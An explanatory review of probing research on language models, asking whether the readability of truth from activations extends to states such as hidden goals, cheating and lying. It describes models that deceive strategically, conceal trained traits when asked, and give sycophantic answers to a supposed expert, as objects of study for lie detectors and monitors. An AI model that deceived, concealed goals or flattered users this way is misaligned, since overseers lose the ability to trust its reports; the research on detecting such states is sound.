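# Does the ease of reading truth inside language models extend to their other internal states?

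## What does it mean to read a state off a language model?

Probing studies a language model through the numbers it computes instead of the text it writes. A researcher records those numbers while the model processes many examples, then trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect from the numbers alone whether some property is present. The best-known case is truth. After a model processes a plain factual statement, a probe can usually classify the statement correctly as true or false. Developers would like to read other states in the same way, such as whether a model represents its situation as a test, is about to cheat on a task, or has a goal it does not disclose. A model's own reports about these states may be unreliable, so a reading that did not depend on them would be valuable. How far the success with truth supports that hope depends partly on what a probe measures.

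### From text to numbers

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to assign a probability to every possible next token. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of a prompt that breaks off after "New Orleans is in". A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "aardvark" a low one.

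Inside a layer, a step called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the numbers at "Orleans" come to reflect the "New" before it. A small neural network, the multi-layer perceptron, then transforms the numbers at each token separately. Both steps add their output to what is already there:

vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + perceptron output

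This running vector is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes it as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to, so what an early layer adds can remain available to all later layers. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. In Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta used in many probing studies, each list has 8,192 entries. The model has 80 layers, so a ten-token sentence produces 800 lists.

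### How a linear probe works

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. There is one weight per number, so one can picture the weights as an arrow in the same space as the activation, usually called a direction. The weighted sum is the dot product of the activation with this direction. The probe is separate from the model and does not take the prompt as input. Herrmann and Levinstein compare its job to inferring, from a brain scan alone, whether a person believes the claim they are considering.

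Training a probe starts with labelled examples. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) assembled lists of simple true and false statements, such as "The city of Zagreb is in Japan", and ran each one through LLaMA-13B. They recorded the layer 13 activation at the closing full stop, by which point attention could have gathered information from the whole sentence. They trained their probes on 80% of the statements in a list and tested them on the other 20%.

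The simplest way to find a direction is to take the mean activation on the positive examples and subtract the mean on the negative ones. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and that true statements averaged (2, 1) and false ones (0, 1). The difference-of-means direction is then (2, 0), and the point halfway between the averages is (1, 1). If a new statement produces the activation (1.5, 3), its score is 2 × 1.5 + 0 × 3 = 3. The midpoint's score is 2 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 2, and since 3 is more than 2, the probe classes the statement as true. The activation's second number is unusually high, but it doesn't affect the score because the direction's second number is 0.

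Logistic regression searches for the weights instead. It converts the weighted sum into a probability between 0 and 1, measures how badly the probabilities fit the labels, and adjusts the weights in small steps to improve the fit. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes a typical setup. The regression takes the final token's activation at a single layer and runs for 1,000 training steps with a penalty on large weights, using 70% of the data for training and 30% for testing.

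Difference of means and logistic regression can find different directions, for a reason Marks and Tegmark explain. Suppose truth moves the first number in a two-number activation up or down by 1, while some unrelated property of the sentence moves both numbers together by anything from −5 to 5. The unrelated property averages out, so the difference of means still points along the first axis, but individual scores on that axis are very noisy. Logistic regression will settle near the weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second number from the first cancels the unrelated movement and leaves only the effect of truth. That probe classifies this data better, but its weights don't point in the direction that truth moves the activation. This matters for steering, in which researchers add a direction to a model's activations to see whether its behaviour changes. It may also matter on new material,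 since the difference-of-means probes in Marks and Tegmark's tests carried over to other datasets slightly better on average.

Researchers also have to choose which layer and token to read. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, warn that a poor choice can make a readable state look absent. Researchers commonly address this by training a probe at every layer, and sometimes at every token position, then keeping the best. Choosing the probe by its test score would overstate its accuracy, because the best result of many tries is partly luck. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, avoided this by setting aside 10,000 questions used only to choose the layer. Many studies also use cross-validation, in which they split the data into, say, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and rotate until each part has served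 as the test set.

A state is decodable when a probe predicts it better than chance on examples the probe wasn't trained on. A decodable state may still have no effect on what the model does next.

### Scoring a probe

Most probing papers report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Say two true statements score 3 and 1, and two false ones score 2 and 0. The true statement scores higher in three of the four possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. A figure well under 0.5 means the probe ranks the examples backwards.

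Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on each class, so the more common class doesn't dominate the score. If 10 replies in 100 are lies, a detector that labels every reply honest is right 90% of the time but catches no lies. Its balanced accuracy is (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5, the same as random guessing. A detector that catches 6 of the 10 lies and correctly labels 81 of the 90 honest replies scores (0.6 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.75. With four classes instead of two, random guessing scores 0.25.

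AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while balanced accuracy also depends on the threshold. Suppose a new kind of text raises every score by 10, enough to put every statement above the old threshold. The order and the AUROC stay the same, but balanced accuracy falls to 0.5. A good AUROC alone therefore doesn't show that a probe will work as an alarm on unfamiliar text.

### Truth, belief and lying

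Researchers train a truth probe to separate a model's activations on true statements from its activations on false ones. It is hard to say exactly what a probe trained on simple statements detects, because several properties coincide in them. The claim that Zagreb is in Japan is false, a competent model represents it as false, and the model would be lying if it asserted it, so the probe could be detecting any of the three.

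Whether a statement is true depends on what it says and how the world is. The correctness of a model's own answer is different because a researcher can try to predict it before the model answers. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a probe on activations at the last token of a question to predict whether the coming answer would be right. At that point the model has produced no statement that could be true or false, so the probe's score seems closer to a measure of confidence. The score tended to be low when models replied "I don't know".

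A model's beliefs are what it represents as true. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in AI systems, measures accuracy and honesty separately. It compares the model's beliefs with the facts to measure accuracy, and the model's statements with its beliefs to measure honesty. Finding out what a model believes is difficult. Economists can elicit a person's beliefs by offering bets, but Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a language model cannot collect its winnings and may not care about them. They propose that a belief-like representation should be accurate, be logically coherent, and work uniformly across subjects, and that the model should use it in deciding what to output.

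Experimenters who need labels use weaker criteria for belief. In *Telling FIBS*, a study of probes as monitors, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) count a model as believing a statement if it meets any of three conditions. The conversation may contain clear evidence for the statement, such as a tool result that states it. The model may assert the statement once the experimenters remove any pressure to say the opposite. Or the model may have done well in training where success required absorbing the statement. Experimenters can apply these tests without examining the model's internals, so they can use them to check a probe, though each test can mislabel a case.

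Most research on lie detectors defines a lie as a statement the model makes while representing it as false. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) gives the example of a model fine-tuned to say the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still represents the sky as some other colour. It may instead have come to believe the sky is green, or have learned to say so as a reflex.

Philosophers usually also require that a liar intend the listener to believe the statement. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a traditional definition that includes this condition. A speaker can also intend to mislead without lying. For example, a woman who is asked whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week truthfully replies that he has been ill for a fortnight, but leaves out that she met him the night before.

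The worrying case for AI safety is strategic deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines this as systematically trying to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. An opossum plays dead by instinct, while a poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent believes. Smith and colleagues think a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably more like the opossum. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need experiments that change what the model has reason to expect of its audience and check whether its behaviour changes too.

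Four imagined replies to a question about the capital of Australia, which is Canberra, show how these states separate.

| The model represents the capital as | It says | True? | Lie? | Intent to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | "Canberra", to help | Yes | No | No |
| Sydney | "Sydney", by mistake | No | No | No |
| Canberra | "Sydney", because the user wants a wrong option for a quiz | No | Yes | No |
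| Sydney | "Canberra", to mislead the user | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A probe for truth and a probe for lying should agree on the honest, well-informed reply at the top and on the quiz answer, but disagree on the other two replies. A dataset can show which state a probe reads only if it includes replies like those two.

### Does every state have a direction?

Linear probes are based on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. The weak form of the hypothesis covers some concepts, or many in looser statements. The strong form covers all of them, or "all or the vast majority", as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) phrases it. Under the strong form, an activation is roughly a sum of directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present. A failure to read some state would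 then mean only that nobody had found the right direction yet.

The strong form is false as a general rule, since some models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form still holds but supports very few conclusions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, stress that evidence of a direction for one concept does not justify assuming a direction for another. They want researchers to specify the model, the place in the model, the concept and the data for every such claim. An experiment they cite shows why the concept must be specified carefully. Researchers probed a small model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, but probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%.

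### Three routes from truth to other states

The success of truth probes could extend to other states by analogy, by transfer or by questioning. Each of these needs its own evidence, because any one could work where the others fail.

The argument by analogy is that if truth has a readable direction, another state probably has one too, which a new probe could find. Dimofte and colleagues, for example, had language models steer an agent through small grid mazes. Without using a truth probe, they trained new probes on activations from the models' reasoning to predict whether the agent would next go up, down, left or right. In this argument, past results with truth are a reason to try, but the evidence has to come from labelled examples of the new state and a test on examples held back from training.

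Transfer means using the truth probe, unchanged, on a different state. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on one kind of truth, such as truth by definition, and then ran them on replies in which a model had dropped its original answer to agree with the user. To show transfer, a probe must score well on a second state it was never trained on. A bad score does not show that the state is unreadable, because a new probe trained on that state might still read it well.

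Questioning means asking the model about the state and running a lie detector on its answer. One detector might then work for many hidden states for which nobody has labelled examples. Cooney and colleagues tested this on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known trait. One of theirs treats the user as a woman in its private reasoning but denies knowing the user's gender when asked, and the detectors have to flag the denial. This method works only if the detector is reliable on a model's statements about itself, which are very different from statements about cities. The model must also represent the fact in question. If training has left it with a harmful habit that it does not represent, its denial is not a lie, and even a perfect lie detector will label it honest.

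## How easily can truth be read, and why?

All three routes start from the claim that a probe can read truth. Researchers gathered most of the evidence for this claim between 2022 and 2024, though some of the early probes failed on statements containing the word "not".

### Searching without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained their probe without true or false labels so that the method would still work on questions people cannot answer. Instead of labels, they used the constraint that "Yes" and "No" cannot both be right answers to the same question. They ran each question through the model once with each answer and recorded the activation at the last token. They then subtracted the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and did the same for "No", because otherwise the probe could have satisfied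 the constraint just by detecting which word ended the text.

The probe converts each activation into a probability that the text is true. Call this p for the "Yes" text and q for the "No" text. Training looks for weights that make the following quantity small, averaged over all the questions:

loss = (p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)²

The squared difference is zero when p and q add up to 1, as they should if exactly one answer is right. A probe could also achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the loss also includes the square of the smaller probability. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With both at 0.5, it is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The formula doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored the predictions both ways and kept the higher accuracy.

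Across ten datasets and five models, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own answer probabilities. Burns and colleagues left a sixth model out of the average because its training had included most of the datasets. Logistic regression with labels reached 83.7%, so the activations held considerable information that the method, which uses no labels, missed. The method also seemed to stay accurate when the model was given misleading prompts. When they put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of the answers from a model called UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The wrong answers may not have caused the drop, because a footnote mentions that correctly answered questions had much the same effect. The unfamiliar format may have disrupted the model's answers instead.

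### Testing on a new topic

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used labels but tested on unfamiliar subjects. They assembled 6,084 statements on six topics, then trained a classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that one which had learned only topic-specific patterns would fail. Average accuracy was 71% with OPT-6.7B and 83% with LLaMA-2-7B, whose results ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. These figures are slightly inflated because they come from the best of five layers, chosen using the test results. Asking OPT-6.7B directly, with a few labelled examples in the prompt, gave only 54%. Because the classifier was a small nonlinear neural network with three hidden layers, the result showed that truth could be decoded, but not that it corresponded to a single direction in the model's activations.

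They also tested whether the probability a model assigns to a sentence could replace the classifier. It couldn't, because that probability depends heavily on the sentence's length and how common its words are. OPT-6.7B gave "The Earth is flat" a much higher probability than "The world is round and rotates", while the classifier scored the first 0.03 for truth and the second 0.62.

The classifier did worse on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7B had written itself. At the best layer it labelled 64% correctly, partly because it rated too many of them true. Azaria and Mitchell used 30% of the sentences to choose a stricter threshold, and accuracy on the rest was 71%.

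### The word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt this method on LLaMA-30B and got 81 to 83% accuracy on scientific facts, depending on the layer. Then they negated the statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy dropped to between 37 and 41%, below the roughly 50% that guessing would give. Adding 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53 and 60%.

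The search without labels also did poorly on these sentences. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a shorter version of their paper, reports that it was 50 to 57% accurate on simple statements paired with their negations. The probes had achieved a low loss, so they had found something other than truth that behaved consistently across each pair.

Marks and Tegmark suggested that the problem might arise because a model represents both whether a statement is true and how closely the things it mentions are associated. Beijing and China are closely associated whether a sentence asserts or denies that Beijing is in China. Close association therefore goes with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements cannot separate the two properties.

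In 2024 Lennart Bürger and co-authors gave this a simple geometric form, which they found in several LLaMA and Gemma models. One direction, G, separates true from false in every statement. Another, P, also separates them but reverses when the statement contains a negation:

activation ≈ average + t × G + t × n × P

Here t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, while n is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose G is (1, 0), P is (0, 2) and the average is zero. True affirmative statements then lie at (1, 2), false affirmative ones at (−1, −2), true negated ones at (1, −2) and false negated ones at (−1, 2). A difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative statements has the direction (2, 4). It scores true negated statements at 2 × 1 + 4 × (−2) = −6 and false negated ones at +6, so it classifies both groups wrongly. If training includes equal numbers of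 affirmative and negated statements, true statements average (1, 0) and false ones (−1, 0). The direction is then (2, 0), and the probe classifies all four groups correctly.

This may also explain why 550 extra negations helped so little, since they made up only about 3% of Levinstein and Herrmann's training statements. It also fits what Marks and Tegmark saw in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions were at right angles further on and lined up in later layers, as they would if P shrank relative to G.

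Balancing negations removes one confusion, but others remain. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, including Bürger, 2026) tested eight probes on models playing characters such as conspiracy theorists, and many of the probes failed.

### Does the model use the direction?

Marks and Tegmark also wanted to know whether the direction affects what a model does. To find where it might, they gave LLaMA-2-13B the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked whether it was true or false, then replaced single activations with those from the same prompt about Toronto. Replacing the activations over the statement's last word and full stop shifted the model's answer towards "TRUE". Their location suggested that these activations summarise the whole statement, so Marks and Tegmark read and altered activations there.

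In the main experiment, the researchers used difference of means and logistic regression to find truth directions from statements about cities and their negations. They then added each direction to activations at the end of false statements about Spanish vocabulary. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model called the false statement true as confidently as it would a true one. The difference-of-means direction scored 0.85, and subtracting it from true statements to make them seem false scored 0.97. The logistic regression direction scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although the two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. *MURANO* (2026), which presents software for this kind of experiment, repeated the difference-of-means test and got 0.88 and 0.98.

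One of their controls complicates this. They built a dataset of nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely, and trained probes to tell these apart. These probes were poor at detecting truth. They scored below chance on some datasets, since the model's most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. Yet the probes' direction still scored 0.70 and 0.54 when added or subtracted in LLaMA-2-13B. Truth and likelihood nearly coincide in the Spanish statements, so some of the truth direction's effect may come from plausibility. The truth direction had the larger effect, but the experiment doesn't completely separate truth from plausibility.

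Transfer between topics is better evidence that larger models have a general representation of truth. Probes trained on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" classified the Spanish statements with over 95% accuracy in LLaMA-2-13B and 70B. In the 7B model, comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", while in the 70B model they separated in the same direction for both. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the probes in four of the published transfers with classifiers that used only the statements' wording. The probes did substantially better than these classifiers in two of the transfers, while the other two showed a different pattern.

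Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that simple statements leave open whether the direction tracks truth or something close to it, such as being commonly believed. But their results do establish that sufficiently large models contain a direction that separates true statements from false ones across quite different subjects, and that moving activations along it changes whether the model labels a statement true or false.

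### Why a model would keep track of truth

Language models learn to predict text, so it isn't obvious why truth should have its own direction. Azaria and Mitchell proposed that keeping track of truth helps with prediction. For example, a text that says "The sun orbits the Earth" is fairly likely to add that this is an old misconception, while one that says "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to go on to the other planets.

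Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, showed how this could produce a truth direction in a very small, one-layer transformer. The important regularity in its training data was that true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. Real text has some of this regularity too, since an encyclopedia is mostly right and a page of conspiracy theories contains many false claims.

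In the first phase of training, which took only a few steps, the network memorised individual facts, such as which country a city belongs to. Memory alone gives poor predictions in a false passage, because the network predicts the right country and the text names a wrong one. The network can do better by comparing an earlier statement with its memory. If they match, the passage is probably reliable and the network should rely on its memory for the next statement. If they don't, it should spread probability across several answers. In the second, much longer phase, the network learned to separate true from false linearly, and its predictions improved.

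A made-up example shows how much a network can gain by tracking whether earlier statements are true. Suppose half of all passages are true throughout, and in the other half the country after each city is picked at random from ten that include the right one. A network that ignores earlier statements can do no better than give the right country a probability of 0.55 and each of the others 0.05. A network that uses them to identify the kind of passage can give the right country a probability of 1 in true passages and every country 0.1 in the rest. This lowers the average loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual next word, from about 1.68 to 1.15.

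This explains why a model would represent truth, but only partly why the representation would be linear. Components of a transformer read the residual stream by taking weighted sums of its numbers, so later steps can easily use information stored along a direction. In the small model, training produced such a direction without anyone building it in. Ravfogel and colleagues found a similar pattern in pretrained language models, though they present their account as one possible way the direction could arise.

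Training should also lead models to track some other states, for the same reason. An angry character's next line differs from a cheerful one's, so tracking emotions should help a model predict text, as should tracking characters' secret plans. But a hidden goal that the model itself acquired in later training might change all its responses without requiring a signal that the goal is present. The truth signal in the small model is useful because it varies from passage to passage, whereas a goal that is always present may not vary at all.

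### What makes truth convenient to study

Truth is also unusually easy on the researcher. The table compares it with a goal that training has given a model and with emotion.

| Advantage of truth | Does a hidden goal share it? | Does an emotion share it? |
|---|---|---|
| An atlas or dictionary settles the label, whatever the model does. | No. The label is a fact about the model, and researchers can be fairly sure of it only if they trained the goal in. | For emotions in a text, largely, since readers can label them. For a state of the model's own, no. |
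| Changing one word makes a true statement false. | Rarely. Removing the goal usually means changing the model's weights, not a word in the prompt. | Partly. Replacing "won" with "lost" changes the mood of a story but also what happened in it. |
| There are two classes. | Only for a goal already named. The list of possible goals has no end. | No. Emotions are numerous, vary in strength and can mix. |
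| Templates and reference lists produce as many examples as anyone needs. | No. Prompts are plentiful, but each trained model is only one example of having the goal. | Yes for stories, no for independently confirmed states of the model. |
| The end of the statement is a sensible place to look. | No. The goal might matter at any token, or only when an opportunity arises. | Partly. An emotion can build over a passage or belong to one of several characters. |

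Emotion in text has enough of these advantages for researchers to repeat something like the truth experiments, but hidden goals have almost none. The most serious problem is the lack of labels, without which nobody can train a probe in the ordinary way or check whether it works. A goal that researchers assign in the prompt would be easier to study, since they could change it with a few words, but it wouldn't be hidden in the same sense.

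Even for truth, these advantages have limits. To train a probe, someone has to write statements that are indisputably true or false and that the model is likely to know about. "France is hexagonal" is unsuitable because it is only roughly true. People would most like a truth probe for questions where nobody can supply the labels.

### How much does a probe add to the model's own answer?

A probe that reads truth accurately may still be of little use if the model's ordinary output contains the same information. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) reported a large advantage for activations. For each of fifty multiple-choice questions, they took the activation on the correct answer and subtracted the average activation on the wrong ones. They averaged these differences to get a direction, then used it to choose answers to new questions. On ARC-Challenge,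 a test of school science, Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 48% to 80%. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, five models gained between 38 and 52 percentage points.

The advantage disappeared when a model wrote its own answers. Armstrong and colleagues had the model write five candidate answers to each general-knowledge question from TriviaQA, then used the direction from ARC-Challenge to pick one. This gave 35.3% correct, against 36.0% for the model's default answer. Picking a correct answer whenever the five included one would have given 46.7%. They attribute the result to format, because they had found the direction using short answers and the model's own were often full sentences. They have since retitled the paper *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which suggests that the large gains are not their final conclusion.

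The gains may also come partly from comparing the direction with a poor measure of what the model would answer. That baseline picked the option whose text had the highest probability per token after the question. This probability depends on how common the wording is, as Azaria and Mitchell had found for whole sentences, and the model never sees the options side by side. Having the model choose a letter from a list is much closer to how people actually ask multiple-choice questions. Other reports of hidden knowledge that rely on a similar baseline may have the same problem.

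Activations have a smaller advantage in other recent comparisons. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) studied probes that detect a model's errors. Across 14 models, controlling for the output's confidence removed 60.3% of the probes' signal on average. The rest could not be recovered from the output, and its size depended on the model's architecture and training. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added activations to a detector that already used output information. On multiple-choice questions, this raised AUROC by 0.03 for a Qwen model and 0.06 for a Llama model. The gains were below 0.005 on a task about whether identifiers exist in a database, where the detector was already close to perfect.

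Activations can still help when the subject is obscure. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) trained linear models on activations to estimate economic statistics, using a few dozen labelled examples. These estimates were often better than the language model's text answers, especially for less common statistics, and the pattern held for models from 1 to 70 billion parameters. Part of the reason may be that giving an exact figure in text is harder than choosing a multiple-choice letter.

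These results are consistent with the finding that truth has a direction. Reading that direction may be less useful when a model is answering as well as it can, because the output often already contains much of the same information. It should be more useful when there is some reason for a model's output to differ from what it represents as true, but most of these comparisons don't test that.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) suggests why some other states could be easier to read than correctness. In the small models it studied, activations improved predictions of correctness over prompt features by at most about three percentage points, which is within the noise. Whether an answer is correct depends on the world, and a model need not represent it. But the model itself decides whether to refuse a question or make up an answer, so the activations that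 produce that decision must encode it in some form. The same reasoning should apply to a decision to cheat, though the signal might appear only shortly before the model acts.

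## Does a truth probe carry over to other kinds of truth and lying?

Transfer would be the most convenient of the three routes, because a truth probe that worked unchanged on other states would need no new labels. Researchers can first test the probe on states close to the one it was trained on. For example, a probe trained on facts about geography might also work on facts about fictional characters, or on replies in which a model tells users what they want to hear. If it fails in these close cases, researchers can't assume that it works on a state as different from truth as a hidden goal.

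### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues ran the broadest test, mainly on Llama-3.3-70B. They assembled true and false statements of five kinds. Definitional truths follow from the meaning of words, such as that a triangle has three sides. Empirical truths are facts about the world, logical truths follow by inference, and fictional truths hold inside a story, such as that Peter Pan can fly. The ethical statements describe an action and call it wrong or not wrong. They made most of the false statements by adding "not", changing a number or swapping a name, so a probe couldn't succeed just by spotting negation. They presented the statements as the model's own replies, averaged the layer 33 activations over each reply, and trained a logistic regression probe on each kind of statement.

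Every probe scored an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples of its own kind and did well on the other four kinds. The definitional probe, for instance, scored 0.99 on empirical statements. "Peter Pan can fly" is true in the story but not in the real world, so the shared signal can't simply be agreement with reality. It seems closer to whether a statement is correct in the setting it describes.

The probes did much worse on two kinds of lie. One was sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. Ying and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics and took its answers as its beliefs. They then repeated each question after a message containing a supposed expert's short biography and preferred answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted the reply as a lie. The honest examples had the same question and biography, but the expert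 preferred the answer the model had already given. The model switched in only 8.5% of cases.

For the other kind, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and paired this instruction with true and false statements. Because the user had asked for false statements, they counted the true ones as lies and called the set "expectation-inverted".

Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored only about 0.55 on these two sets, barely better than guessing. Both labels are questionable, though. A character who is supposed to be dishonest but says something true has not lied in the usual sense. A probe that detected literal truth should rank these examples backwards and score near 0, while one that detected compliance with the instruction should score near 1. Scores near 0.5 suggest that the probes detect neither reliably.

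In the sycophancy set, the model's internal judgment may sometimes have changed along with its answer, since deferring to a physics professor is often sensible. A truth probe that rated the new answer as true would then be reading that judgment correctly. Ying and colleagues got much the same results when they kept only questions the model had first answered confidently, or only those it had first answered correctly. This makes a change in judgment less likely but doesn't rule it out.

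### Why some probes transfer and others don't

Probes for different kinds of truth might fail to transfer because they point in different directions. The usual way to compare two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Across pairs of datasets, this cosine accounted for only 56% of the variation in transfer (an R² of 0.56). Ying and colleagues got a far better prediction from a variant called the Mahalanobis cosine:

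cos(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Here a and b are the two probes' directions, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. On the test data, aᵀΣa is the variance of the first probe's scores, bᵀΣb is the variance of the second probe's scores, and aᵀΣb is the covariance between the two sets of scores. The expression is therefore the correlation between the two probes' scores on the same examples.

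Suppose each activation consists of two numbers that vary independently, the first with a variance of 4 and the second with a variance of 0.01. One probe has the direction (1, 3) and the other (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9) / 10 = −0.8, so they look almost opposite. Their Mahalanobis cosine is (4 − 0.09) / (4 + 0.09), or about 0.96. The two probes rank examples almost identically because the second number hardly varies, so it hardly affects either probe's scores.

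Real activations are like this on a larger scale. In Ying and colleagues' data, activations effectively varied in fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions, and disagreement between probes in the remaining dimensions made little difference. The Mahalanobis cosine predicted transfer with an R² of 0.98. It should predict transfer well, because a probe trained on the test domain ranks that domain's examples almost perfectly, and another probe whose scores closely follow it must rank them well too.

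This calculation can't predict how well a probe will do on a kind of lie that nobody has labelled, because it needs a probe trained on labelled examples of that kind. It does show that a low ordinary cosine between two truth probes is weak evidence that a model represents the two kinds of truth separately.

### One notion of truth or several?

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their domains together, it did about as well on each domain as the best individual probe, including on the two kinds of lie. They concluded that a general truth direction exists and that training on one domain usually fails to find it. They proposed a "truthfulness spectrum", in which some directions work for every domain, some for a few and some for only one.

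Earlier work had concluded that models have several separate notions of truth. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct on ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics and film reviews. The signal was strongest at the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about Connecticut's capital. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, reading there instead of at the last token raised AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on trivia and from 0.74 to 0.92 on mathematics. On other datasets, most probes scored above 0.5 but rarely beat a simple baseline that used the model's output probabilities, except between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts. The test also favored the probes, because Orgad and colleagues counted a reversed ranking as a success.

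Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found the same clustering on seven datasets with Qwen-2.5-7B. Probes transferred among general-knowledge datasets but poorly to biology or mathematics, and most pairs of directions had cosines below 0.5. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) compares correctness directions from school science, biology and TruthfulQA, and no pair had a cosine above 0.31 in any of five models. These are ordinary cosines, which may understate what the probes share, but that doesn't explain the poor transfer that Azizian and colleagues measured directly.

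The two groups of studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Ying and colleagues' five main datasets contain statements written in advance, while Orgad and Azizian and their colleagues tried to predict errors in a model's own answers. A model can get a sum wrong because it slipped in one step and a trivia question wrong because it never learned the answer, and there is no obvious reason for both errors to leave the same trace. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that error probes mainly detect whether the model is recalling stored knowledge. The probes caught errors that had no strong association with the subject of the question, with AUROCs of about 0.86 to 0.93. Errors that come from a strong but misleading association are harder to detect because the model produces them in much the same way as correct answers. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026)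 similarly describes two sources of the truthfulness signal. When the model has the relevant knowledge, the signal depends mostly on information passing from the question to the answer. When the model lacks it, the signal comes from patterns within the answer itself.

Joint training can also succeed when a model represents several kinds of truth separately. Suppose the truth of factual statements moves only the first number in an activation, up or down by 1, and honesty towards an expert moves only the second. A probe for facts has the direction (1, 0) and a probe for sycophancy has (0, 1). Neither works on the other's data. A probe trained on both will find (1, 1), which classifies both sets perfectly even though they have no direction in common. It would still fail on a third kind of lie that moved a third number. Azizian and colleagues found signs of this. Training one probe on all seven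 datasets worked about as well as adding up seven separately trained probes, and performance still dropped substantially when a probe was trained on six datasets and tested on the seventh.

Ying and colleagues call a direction general if it classifies every domain, so (1, 1) would qualify. Under that definition, their claim and the claim that there are several notions of truth can both be true. The good transfer among their five kinds of truth is stronger evidence of something shared, because in those tests the probe had no training examples from the target domain.

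They also looked for the different levels of their spectrum by erasing directions. To erase a direction, they subtracted each activation's component along it, so that no later probe could use it. For example, erasing (1, 0) from the activation (3, 2) leaves (0, 2). They trained a probe on all domains, erased its direction, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated the process. The first five directions they found, all at right angles to one another, were each fairly accurate across all domains. The first had accuracies ranging from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a test about concealed insider trading. After erasing these and others that only some domains shared, they could still find directions that worked in one domain and were near chance elsewhere. These directions were bound to transfer poorly, since the procedure had already removed most of what the domains shared,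 but it didn't guarantee that they would still be accurate in their own domain.

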